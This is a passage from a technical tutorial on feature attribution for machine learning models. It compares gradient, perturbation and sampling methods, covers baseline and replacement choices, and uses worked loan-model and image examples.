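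Integrated gradients scores need to be interpreted as carefully as Shapley values, which they happen to equal in this example. The total of 1.5 is the effect of a real intervention, and anyone can check it by running the model once on the applicant's file and once on the file of zeros. The 0.5 for $x_1$ is a share of that total, even though removing $x_1$ alone still changes nothing. How the total is divided also depends on the path. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients assigns everything to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective".

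Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study, including occlusion and integrated gradients, can produce scores that add up to the effect of removing a group of features, for groups of every size, unless the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is not enough to record how features interact. In a test on a handwritten digit, they removed pixels in order of their scores. The occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first because it had found the pixels that matter individually, but after about 20 pixels it was overtaken by the integrated gradients ranking, which had found the pixels that matter when many are removed together.

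### When SmoothGrad and LIME give the same answer

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of many perturbed inputs, and SmoothGrad averages derivatives, so the two appear to have little in common. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, show that a variant of LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad once both have enough samples. The variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the features where ordinary LIME switches them on and off. It then fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares and reports the coefficients. Both methods converge to

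$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma),$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If every feature gets independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the score of feature $i$ is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by $\sigma^2$. A feature scores highly if the output tends to be high when the noise happens to push the feature up.

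The conditions are strict. The features must be continuous, both methods must draw from the same Gaussian, and the fitted model must be linear, with equal weight on every noisy copy and no penalty that favours simpler fits. Ordinary LIME does not meet several of them.

The equality also requires a model without jumps, which rules out random forests, but the theorem omits this condition. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function, and the lemma behind it requires only a derivative that exists almost everywhere and has a finite average. A threshold test, such as "is income above 30,000?", meets this requirement but breaks the equality. Its slope is 0 on both sides of the threshold, so SmoothGrad gives 0. Yet for an applicant exactly on the threshold, noise puts half of the copies on each side, and with $\sigma = 1$ the fitted line has a slope of about 0.4.

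The two methods also converge at different speeds. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while for C-LIME it grows slightly faster than the number of features. This difference makes sense because a backward pass returns a slope for every feature, while a forward pass returns one number. In their experiments, about 100 samples were enough to bring the two explanations close, but the datasets had only 2, 11 and 15 features.

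### Estimating a gradient through an API

The covariance formula contains no derivatives, so someone with only query access can estimate it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, do this with a likelihood-ratio estimator, which for Gaussian noise $z_k$ is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x + z_k)\, z_k .$$

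The average weights each noise pattern in proportion to the output it produced, so patterns that raise the output contribute the most. In expectation, this average equals the quantity in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues.

The estimate is very rough on images. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the true gradient by cosine similarity, where 100% means the two point in the same direction. The similarity was 11.4% with 10,000 noisy copies of an image and 20.5% with 100,000. Some of the gap is expected, because the estimator approaches the smoothed gradient rather than the plain one used in the comparison. But most of it probably comes from estimating about 150,000 slopes from one number per query. Adding noise to only a small random block of the image at a time helps, and the similarity reached 38.5% with blocks of 10% of the image's size. Maps from estimated gradients nevertheless did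 slightly better than maps from true ones on a standard deletion benchmark, which suggests that being closer to the gradient does not improve a map's score on it.

An estimated gradient also saturates wherever the true one does. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, show this for an S-shaped function, whose estimated slope shrinks towards 0 as its output approaches the maximum. Their method, GEEX, therefore estimates gradients at points along the path from a baseline and adds them up, as integrated gradients does. Using too few points, or too few queries at each point, introduces error, and the scores add up to the change in output only when there are enough samples. GEEX would be unnecessary for the one-feature function $g$, because two forward passes give the exact answer, 1. It makes more sense for a pixel-by-pixel map of an image, if running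 the model many times is practical.

### Mask optimisation

There are also perturbation methods that need gradients. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the part of an image most responsible for a classifier's decision. They allow mask entries between 0 and 1, so that a pixel can be partly replaced, and search for the mask that lowers the class score most while removing little. With 1 for "keep", the search solves

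$$\min_{z \in [0,1]^d}\; f(x \text{ under mask } z) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - z_i) + \mu\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The second term penalizes every pixel removed. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask entries, so it favours connected patches over scattered dots. (Sarpong and Commey penalize $z$, which works only if 1 means "remove"; otherwise the best mask would delete the whole image.) The analyst has to choose $\lambda$ and $\mu$. A later version, extremal perturbations, replaces the penalty on removed pixels with a fixed mask area, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune.

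Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, and its objective applies to any model that accepts a masked image. But minimising it usually involves gradient descent, which needs backward passes. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) estimates that one explanation takes hundreds of forward and backward operations. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to the mask value $z_i$ is again gradient times input: $(x_i - b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, evaluated at the masked input.

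Mask optimisation can therefore fail on redundant features too. For example, in the three-feature model with $\lambda = 0.3$ and no smoothness term, a search that starts from the full input removes $x_3$, because that lowers the output by 0.5 and adds a penalty of only 0.3. It leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ in place, because their slopes are 0, and stops at an objective of 1.3. Removing all three features would have given 0.9. A search that starts with every mask entry at 0.4 reaches this solution, because $x_1 + x_2$ is then below the cap.

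The mask may also exploit the network's weaknesses. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns that the search may create artefacts in the image that degrade the network's performance without highlighting the important pixels. The claim about the input still holds, because the mask did lower the output, but it tells us little about the object in the picture.

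### Comparing gradients with real interventions

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison, ranking a language model's internal components by their effect on its answer. The real intervention copies one component's activation from a run on a contrasting prompt into the original run, then measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. This requires a forward pass for every component. The gradient alternative takes less compute. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of that preference in the original run, which is gradient times input with the contrasting prompt as the baseline.

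On a benchmark with four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker gradient methods agreed with the researchers' own mask-learning method about attention heads, which move information between words. They clearly disagreed with it about MLP blocks, which process each word's position separately. Rankings from real interventions resembled those of the mask-learning method, but so did rankings from two methods that rely on a backward pass, expected gradients and AttnLRP. Expected gradients takes slopes at random points between the two runs, while AttnLRP modifies the rules of the backward pass. The evidence is therefore stronger against relying on a single slope at the original input than against using gradients in general.

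Arora and colleagues also prove that after one training step, the expected scores of their mask-learning method are a centred form of integrated gradients. The scores depart from this form only with further training. As a reason to train further, they cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that methods with complete and linear scores, such as integrated gradients, may predict a model's response to local changes no better than random guessing. The score of 0.5 for $x_1$ is a mild example, since removing $x_1$ has no effect.

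These experiments ranked internal components, so they don't measure how inaccurate gradients are for words or pixels. Inputs can saturate too, but the size of the error may differ.

### Words and yes-or-no fields

Gradients measure the effect of small changes to a feature, but a word can't change by a small amount. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gradient methods work on those numbers. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline embedding of all zeros. Integrated gradients then scales every word's embedding up from zero to its full value, and the points along the way are generally not the embeddings of any words. The scores therefore describe how the network responds to embeddings that no typed prompt could produce. A user can, however, delete a word and check the effect through an API.

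The yes-or-no fields of the loan model have the same problem. If the lender's programmers replace $x_3$ with $x_3^2$ in the formula, every possible applicant gets the same score, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, but the gradient for the job field doubles from 0.5 to 1. Integrated gradients can also change. If the programmers replace $x_2$ with $x_2^2$ inside the capped sum, applicants' scores stay the same, but the missed payment's share rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and the court order's falls to 0.38. Occlusion's scores don't change in either case, because it runs the model only on files that could exist. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the issue by dropping the categorical columns from their datasets.

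Gradients can still be useful for text if the explainer uses them to shortlist words and then deletes those words to measure their effects. The shortlist may omit redundant words, for the same reason that the gradient omits $x_1$.

### Which method to use

| Access | Type of input | Change of interest | Budget | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internals | Continuous | Very small, such as a slight measurement error | One forward and one backward pass | Gradient |
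| Internals | Continuous, with an erratic slope | Small random changes to all features | One forward and one backward pass per noisy copy | SmoothGrad |
| Internals | Continuous | From the baseline to the input, with all features moving together | 20 to 300 gradient calls | Integrated gradients |
| Internals | Images | Removal of the smallest region that matters | Hundreds of forward and backward passes | Mask optimisation, from several starting masks |
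| Internals | Long texts | Deletion of a few influential words | One backward pass, then one forward pass per shortlisted word | Gradient times input as a shortlist, then deletion |
| Queries only | A few continuous features | Small random changes to all features | About 100 forward passes in small tests | C-LIME or a likelihood-ratio estimate |
| Queries only | Any | Removal of one feature | One forward pass per feature, plus the original | Occlusion |
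| Queries only | Any, with likely redundancy | Removal of several features together | One forward pass per group tested | Group removal |

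## Choosing the features and what replaces them

Occlusion and group removal both require the analyst to choose which features to remove and what to replace them with. These decisions can affect the scores more than the choice between two named methods.

### The unit of removal

Columns are the obvious features in a table, but a single column isn't always a sensible unit. Suppose a lender records the applicant's town in a set of yes-or-no columns, one per town. Changing only one column creates an applicant who lives in two towns or in none, so the explainer should change the whole set together. Grouping can also change the finding. In the loan model, removing the missed payment and the court order together lowered the risk score, but removing either alone did not.

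In a short text, the usual units are words or tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. Images have no ready-made units apart from pixels, and single pixels are a poor choice. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) points out that the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels, so replacing one is unlikely to change the output much. Using single pixels also requires many more runs of the model. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, occlusion takes 50,176 perturbed runs with single pixels, 196 with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and 49 with a 7 by 7 grid.

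Larger units give a coarser explanation. If a square covers half of a dog's ear and some of the lawn behind it, the reader can't tell from its score how much each contributed. Superpixels reduce this problem because their borders follow the picture's contents. SLIC, a common algorithm for computing superpixels, assigns every pixel to the nearest of several centres, measuring distance in both colour and position. It then recalculates the centres and repeats the process until they settle.

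Pihlgren and Främling tested how much these decisions matter. They split the explanation of an image into steps (dividing the image, choosing masks, replacing segments and calculating scores) and combined the options for each step into more than 300 explainers. They ran them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three image classifiers, which took close to a billion model calls.

To judge an explanation, they blanked out the image in stages, once from the lowest-scored pixels up and once from the highest-scored down. With a good explanation, the output stays high in the first case and falls quickly in the second, so their measure is the difference between the two average outputs. The table gives this difference in percent for a grid of 49 squares and for about 49 superpixels, with four formulas for calculating scores:

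| Segments | Scores assigned to | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Whole segments | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Pixels, by blending | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels | Whole segments | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels | Pixels, by blending | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

PDA and RISE compare the model's average output when a segment is kept and when it is replaced, while LIME and SHAP fit a linear model. The "smoothing" in the paper's title refers to blending, in which each replaced segment fades out towards its edges. The explainer uses the same fade to mix the scores of neighbouring segments into a score for each pixel.

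Switching from a grid to superpixels adds 2.2 to 2.9 points when each segment gets a single score, while the best and worst formulas within a row differ by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. The claim about smoothing has weaker support. Blending adds 1.6 to 2.1 points on a grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 on superpixels, which is less than the gap between formulas. Some of the gain from blending may come from the test itself, because without blending all the pixels in a segment tie, and the test removes tied pixels in an arbitrary order.

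The formula also matters much more in some cases than it does on average. With only 50 random masks per image, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8% while PDA and RISE scored 16.0%. Pihlgren and Främling acknowledge that nobody knows whether explanations that score higher on this measure are more useful to people.

### What goes in the gap

The replacement value determines what the score measures, because a score is always a difference between the original feature and something else.

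| Replacement | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|
| A constant, such as black or zero | The effect of having this value instead of the constant |
| A blurred copy | The effect of fine detail, with colour and rough shape still in place |
| An inpainted patch, which a generative model draws to match its surroundings | The effect of having this content instead of what the rest of the image suggests |
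| Values from the data, regardless of the kept features (marginal) | The effect of setting this input, while the remaining inputs vary as usual |
| Values from the data that fit the kept features (conditional) | How much this value tells us about the output, given the kept features |
| Values that follow from a causal graph of the world | The effect on the output of changing this fact in the world, including through other features |

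The constant needs little justification for the loan model's yes-or-no fields, because each field has only one other value, but it does need justification for images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, list black, random colours, noise and blur among the common choices, and find no clear justification for treating any of them as a good stand-in for absence. Black is popular partly because it corresponds to zero, but many image models first subtract the average colour of the training set, so zero then means that average colour.

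Replacing a feature with a constant also hides its importance if it already looks like that constant. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) mentions that some brain scans contain patches that are already black. Blacking out such a patch changes nothing, so its occlusion score is zero even if the model relies on the patch being dark.

Inpainting produces more natural pictures, but it can also hide a feature's importance. If a generative model redraws a Pomeranian's missing face from its body, the classifier's probability for "pomeranian" may barely change. The face then gets a low score because the rest of the picture was enough to reconstruct it, even though the classifier may rely heavily on the face.

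The amount of computation also depends on the replacement. Replacing features with a constant takes one forward pass per mask. If the explainer draws 100 replacements from data for each mask and averages the outputs, removing the squares of a 49-square grid one at a time takes 4,900 forward passes instead of 49. Inpainting also requires running the generative model.

### Marginal and conditional sampling

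Suppose an explanation method keeps a loan applicant's income and removes her other features. With marginal sampling, it takes every row in the dataset, replaces the income with hers, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. With conditional sampling, it averages the outputs only over rows whose income already matches hers. The two averages agree if income is unrelated to the other columns, but otherwise they can differ considerably.

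The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which Janzing and colleagues use to distinguish setting a variable from observing it, shows how this affects the scores. The two features are always equal in the data, and in half of the cases both are 1. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

| Features kept at 1 | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
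| Both | 1 | 1 |

The averages differ only when the explainer keeps only $x_2$, because conditional sampling then drops the rows with $x_1 = 0$ and marginal sampling does not. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders of adding the two features. With conditional sampling, $x_2$ gets 1/4, the same as $x_1$, although $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. With marginal sampling, $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1/2.

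Janzing and colleagues call marginal sampling the interventional choice because the inputs cause the output, and entering a new value for $x_2$ does not change the value entered for $x_1$. In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average was the right choice, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by getting closer to the conditional average made it worse.

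Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the same side with a linear model. Let two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the model be $\beta_2 x_2$, so that $x_1$ plays no part. The conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ is then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\, x_1 .$$

With a correlation of 0.8, $\beta_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 1$, the unused feature gets a score of 0.4. Rozenfeld also shows that with two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal graphs, one with an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and one with the arrow reversed. He concludes that conditional sampling treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally flawed".

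This is too harsh unless someone claims that the conditional score is a causal effect. The score is correct as a measure of information, since anyone who learns that $x_2 = 1$ in the first example can be certain that the output is 1. Rozenfeld himself cites a more lenient view, which recommends marginal sampling for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional sampling for those that are "true to the data". The danger is that readers confuse the two. If a lender's model ignores applicants' postcodes, its report could still give postcode a nonzero conditional score, and a reader could take this as proof that the model uses it.

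The main objection to marginal sampling is that it creates impossible inputs. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the two-feature example, half of the runs with $x_2$ fixed at 1 use the input $(0, 1)$, which never occurs. This does no harm for $f$, but consider

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(1 - x_1)\,x_2 .$$

On the two inputs that occur, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, $h$ gives the same outputs as $f$, so in practice it only returns 0 or 1. On the impossible input $(0, 1)$, it returns 10. This raises the marginal average with $x_2$ fixed at 1 from 0.5 to 5.5, and changes the Shapley values for the input $(1, 1)$ to $-2$ for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$.

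Conditional sampling gives 1/4 to each feature for both $f$ and $h$, because it runs them only on inputs that occur. It would also give 1/4 to each feature for a model that returns $x_2$. It therefore cannot show which of two duplicate columns a model uses, since that requires an impossible input. Conditional sampling is also hard to carry out when there are many columns, because few or no rows match the kept values exactly. The explainer then needs a second model to estimate the missing values, and errors in that model affect the scores.

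### Sampling from a causal graph

Neither kind of sampling shows how the loan applicant's score would change if she changed jobs, because that depends on how changing one fact affects others. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use these causal relations to choose the replacement values. Their explainer takes a causal graph of the real-world features and applies Pearl's do-operator to them, whereas Janzing and colleagues apply it to the numbers entered into the model. Setting a feature then changes its effects in the graph but not its causes.

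In their main example, a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. They compare two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. To add some numbers, suppose each degree brings 100 more rentals, and the average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 15 in that part of autumn and 5 in winter. On both days, the model predicts 300 more rentals than average.

| Scores | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
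|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | +250 | +50 | −250 | +550 |
| Causal, season always first | +500 | −200 | −500 | +800 |

The marginal scores are identical for the two days. When the season comes first in the causal order, the causal scores show that the autumn day was cold for the time of year and the winter day was warm. Heskes and colleagues consider this closer to how people explain events, since people compare what happened with what is normal in the circumstances. They also object that marginal scores leave out root causes that act only through other features, such as a genetic marker.

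Using a causal graph can also leave a feature with no credit. If the model used only the season and ignored temperature, setting the temperature would not change the season, so temperature would get a causal score of 0. Its conditional score would still not be 0, because knowing the temperature helps predict the season.

Heskes and colleagues present their choice as an alternative to that of Janzing and colleagues, but the two choices measure different effects. Entering a different season into the model without changing the temperature would not change the predicted number of rentals, and the marginal score correctly reflects this. A real change of season would change the prediction, because the temperature would change too.

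This second answer depends on having the right graph. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce the same data about the features, so such data alone cannot show which graph is right. Their method accepts a partly specified graph, such as an ordering of groups of features, but the analyst still has to know the ordering. If the analyst draws an arrow the wrong way, the method may attribute an effect to a feature that does not have it.

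### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution inputs include impossible combinations of table entries, photographs with a black square in them, and sentences full of placeholder tokens. Training on normal examples does little to make a model respond sensibly to any of them.

The measured effect is real even when the altered input is unlike normal ones. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the cause of a drop in confidence is not ambiguous, because the explainer replaced the features and, for this trained model, the replacement lowered the output. But this result does not by itself justify conclusions about normal inputs. If replacing a dog's face with black lowered the probability of "dog", it follows that the model recognises dogs by their faces only if the missing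 face caused the drop, rather than the strange black shape.

Hase and colleagues think that this misleads people about where an explanation comes from. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs that the training data did not cover, the model's output depends more on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Their example is a language model that judges whether single words are positive or negative. If the explainer replaces the word with a mask token, which marks a missing word, every explanation depends on the model's output for that token, and no training example taught the model what that output should be.

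#### Shuffled columns

Breiman's permutation test, which shuffles one column and measures the loss of accuracy, is marginal sampling applied to a whole dataset. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, warn that if a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on records of pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch measured the error on simulated data, where they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and only the first two were ever correlated. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated this 50 times. With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the two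 correlated features above the three others of equal weight, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. The linear models still ranked them correctly.

A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, so the data lay along a diagonal band. Shuffling spreads the test points over the whole square, including corners with almost no data. In a corner, each tree in the forest bases its prediction on data from one end of the band or the other, and changing $x_2$ can switch which end it uses.

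The forest therefore does respond to $x_2$ in the corners, and the permutation score correctly reflects this. But the score is misleading about the process that produced the data, in which $x_2$ has no effect, and it exaggerates how much $x_2$ matters to the forest's predictions on real cases. The linear models avoided the problem because the true relationship was linear, so their fit also held in the empty corners. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

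#### Blacked-out patches

Jain and colleagues found a similar problem in images. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and compared two classifiers. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer, they left the patches out, because a transformer takes an image as a set of tokens, one per patch, and can run on fewer of them.

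With half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", perhaps because a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant patches first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, they had little to do with the original object. ViT-S kept most of its predictions, and when it changed one, the new class was usually related to the old.

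The problem also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. The explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would. Removing the top patches of ResNet-50's own explanation changed its predictions no faster than removing random patches. For ViT-S, removing the top patches of its own explanation changed predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

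The comparison changes both the network and how patches are removed. Transformers are generally less affected by missing regions, so not all of the difference comes from blacking out patches. API users can't leave out tokens, because that requires control over the model's forward pass, but they can repeat the colour test. If the highest-scored patches change when grey replaces black, the explanation depends more on the replacement than on the picture.

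#### Missing words

For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded the loss of accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to the replacements.

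The two best methods were replacing a token with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to it. The better of these beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for integrated gradients on text, was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token.

The method with the most realistic-looking replacements was often the worst. It used a language model to fill in plausible words and averaged over the results, and it regularly fell more than 10 points behind the best method. This is surprising because, with a perfect classifier and perfect fill-ins, the average would give the best possible guess from the remaining words. The fill-ins were probably poor, especially when most of the sentence was missing, as replacements that look natural individually can still come from the wrong distribution.

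### Reducing the problem

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unusual. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average.

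Retraining also changed the explanations. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a random search through subsets of words could find a few words that kept the standard model as confident as it was on the full text. For the retrained model, even the best subset it found lowered confidence by about 15 points. Hase and colleagues think that unusual inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1. If so, some of the subsets that seemed to explain the standard model's decisions kept its confidence high only because it behaves erratically on fragments.

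Someone who has to explain a finished model cannot retrain it, because the retrained model would be a different one. Sridhar and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. In their example, a classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but predicts "healthy" when the explainer blacks out irrelevant parts of the scan and leaves the tumour visible. Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It fits the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's original prediction on the full input. MCal needs only the raw class scores and can match or outperform retraining in their tests.

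One weakness of MCal is that it always corrects towards the prediction on the full input, even when the mask covers the tumour. "Healthy" may then be a reasonable answer, but MCal learns to push it back towards "tumour". Sridhar and colleagues' measure of bias, the shift in how often the model predicts each class, has a similar problem, because hiding tumours should make "healthy" more common. They partly address this by showing that the shift persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. Even so, an explanation made with MCal describes the corrected model rather than the original one.

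*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep perturbed rows of a table close to the data. One method restricts shuffling to values that fit the other columns. Another uses knockoffs, synthetic columns that reproduce the correlations between the real ones. The paper reports that its methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. However, restricted shuffling is a form of conditional sampling, so it also makes it harder to tell which of two closely related columns the model uses.

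Another approach is to separate responses that also appear on complete inputs from those that don't. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares pairs of images with the same object but different backgrounds, revealing both images gradually from an uninformative start. In an audit of 72 image models, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Responses that agreed with a clear difference between the complete images barely changed, while responses on pairs whose complete images gave nearly the same output more than quadrupled. *DECAF* does not attribute all of these to unnatural inputs, since uncertainty near a decision boundary could also produce them.

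Unusual inputs also let a dishonest developer hide a model's use of attributes such as race or gender. Sridhar and colleagues cite work on models built to conceal this from explainers. A model could detect unnatural inputs and ignore race in them, while still using it for real applicants. An auditor who ran only perturbed files would then see accurately how the model treats those files, but not how it treats real applicants.

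### Editing a property instead of covering a region

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, avoid black squares by changing a property of the picture, such as the colour of a dog's fur. They give an image-editing model a text instruction and increase its strength in steps, so that the fur gradually darkens. They then run the classifier on each version and average the size of the change in output per step:

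$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\nabla_X f(I_k)\right| ,$$

where $I_k$ is the $k$-th version of the image and $X$ is the property. Despite the gradient sign, the method needs no backward pass, because it estimates each slope from the outputs for neighbouring versions. Gradual editing can reveal effects that a single replacement would miss. For example, an age classifier might give a higher age as brown hair turns grey, then a lower one as it turns white, if many young people in its training data have platinum-blonde hair.

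To test the method, Penzel and Denzler trained one cat-or-dog classifier on ordinary data, another on dark cats and light dogs, and a third on light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened the fur in a photograph of a light-furred dog, which changed the predictions of both biased classifiers but not of the ordinary one. The method's scores were almost the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, so only the changed predictions revealed the bias on this photograph. The scores differed more clearly when averaged over all the test images of dark cats, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

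They also compared how well their score and heatmap methods predicted whether an edit would change a classifier's output. For the biased classifiers, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time, while the best heatmap method, occlusion, reached about 68%. This advantage is less impressive because their score is calculated from the classifier's outputs during the same edit.

An edited photograph may look natural and still not isolate the property. The editing model learned from pictures in which properties occur together, so when it makes someone's hair grey it could also add wrinkles, and an age classifier might respond to those. Conditional sampling has the same problem, since the editor also changes whatever usually accompanies the requested change. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that a model trained only on observed images cannot in general learn the effects of interventions. However,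 the editor they use was also trained on synthetic before-and-after pairs, and they inspect the edited images and report some failures. Inspection can catch added wrinkles, but it may miss changes in texture that affect a classifier but are too faint for a person to notice.

A second edit can serve as a control. Penzel and Denzler also darkened the background of the dog photograph, and the outputs changed less than a tenth as much as when they darkened the fur. The same editor made both changes, so any traces it leaves in every picture cannot explain most of the fur effect. The control does not rule out that the editor also changed other features of the dog when it darkened the fur.

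Some properties can be changed without a generative editor. Skin-lesion classifiers can learn to associate coloured patches with harmless moles, because the patches often appear next to moles in the training photographs. Penzel and Denzler pasted such patches into pictures of melanomas. The score of a ResNet-18 trained on biased data was nearly nine times that of one trained without patches, and the biased network began to classify the melanomas as harmless. In another experiment, they photographed toy animals on a turntable, which changes a real object's orientation without leaving editing traces.

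All of these tests require someone to name the property first. An editor could have removed the copyright watermark from the horse pictures, but only after someone suspected that it mattered. Sliding a grey square across a picture could have revealed the watermark's influence without that suspicion.

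## Masking features one at a time or in random groups

After choosing the features and their replacement values, the explainer still has to decide which masks to run and how to turn the outputs into scores. The three-feature model, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.5\,x_3$, has only eight masks, so an explainer can run them all:

| Features kept | Output | Features kept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |
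| $x_1$ | 1 | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | All | 1.5 |

Occlusion uses four of these outputs. RISE and LIME, which remove features in random groups, can use all eight.

### Occlusion

On an image, occlusion takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the complete image and record the output $f(x)$.
2. Place a patch in one corner and replace the pixels under it.
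3. Run the model again and calculate the patch's score, $s_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } P \text{ replaced})$.
4. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until the patches have covered the image.
5. If patches overlap, give each pixel the average score of the patches that covered it.

The user chooses the patch size and the stride. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based heat map, compares patches from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels on a picture of a cat and chooses 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. This is a judgement about how the map looks, and a different patch size could better identify what the model relies on.

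A stride shorter than the patch gives a smoother map but takes more runs. A square of 64 by 64 pixels with a stride of 8 has 441 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The square covers a pixel in the middle of the image 64 times but a corner pixel only once. If the explainer adds up the scores instead of averaging them, as the algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) does, the corners get low totals even if every patch has the same effect. The algorithm also divides the map by its sum, so maps can look the same whether occlusion hardly changes the output or changes it a lot.

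A patch's score is a signed effect. A positive score means the region is evidence for the class, while *Grad-CAM* interprets a negative score as a possible sign of another object that the model confuses with the class. Given the original output, anyone can check a single patch's score by running the model once more. A pixel's score is harder to check if patches overlap, because it may be an average of 64 effects.

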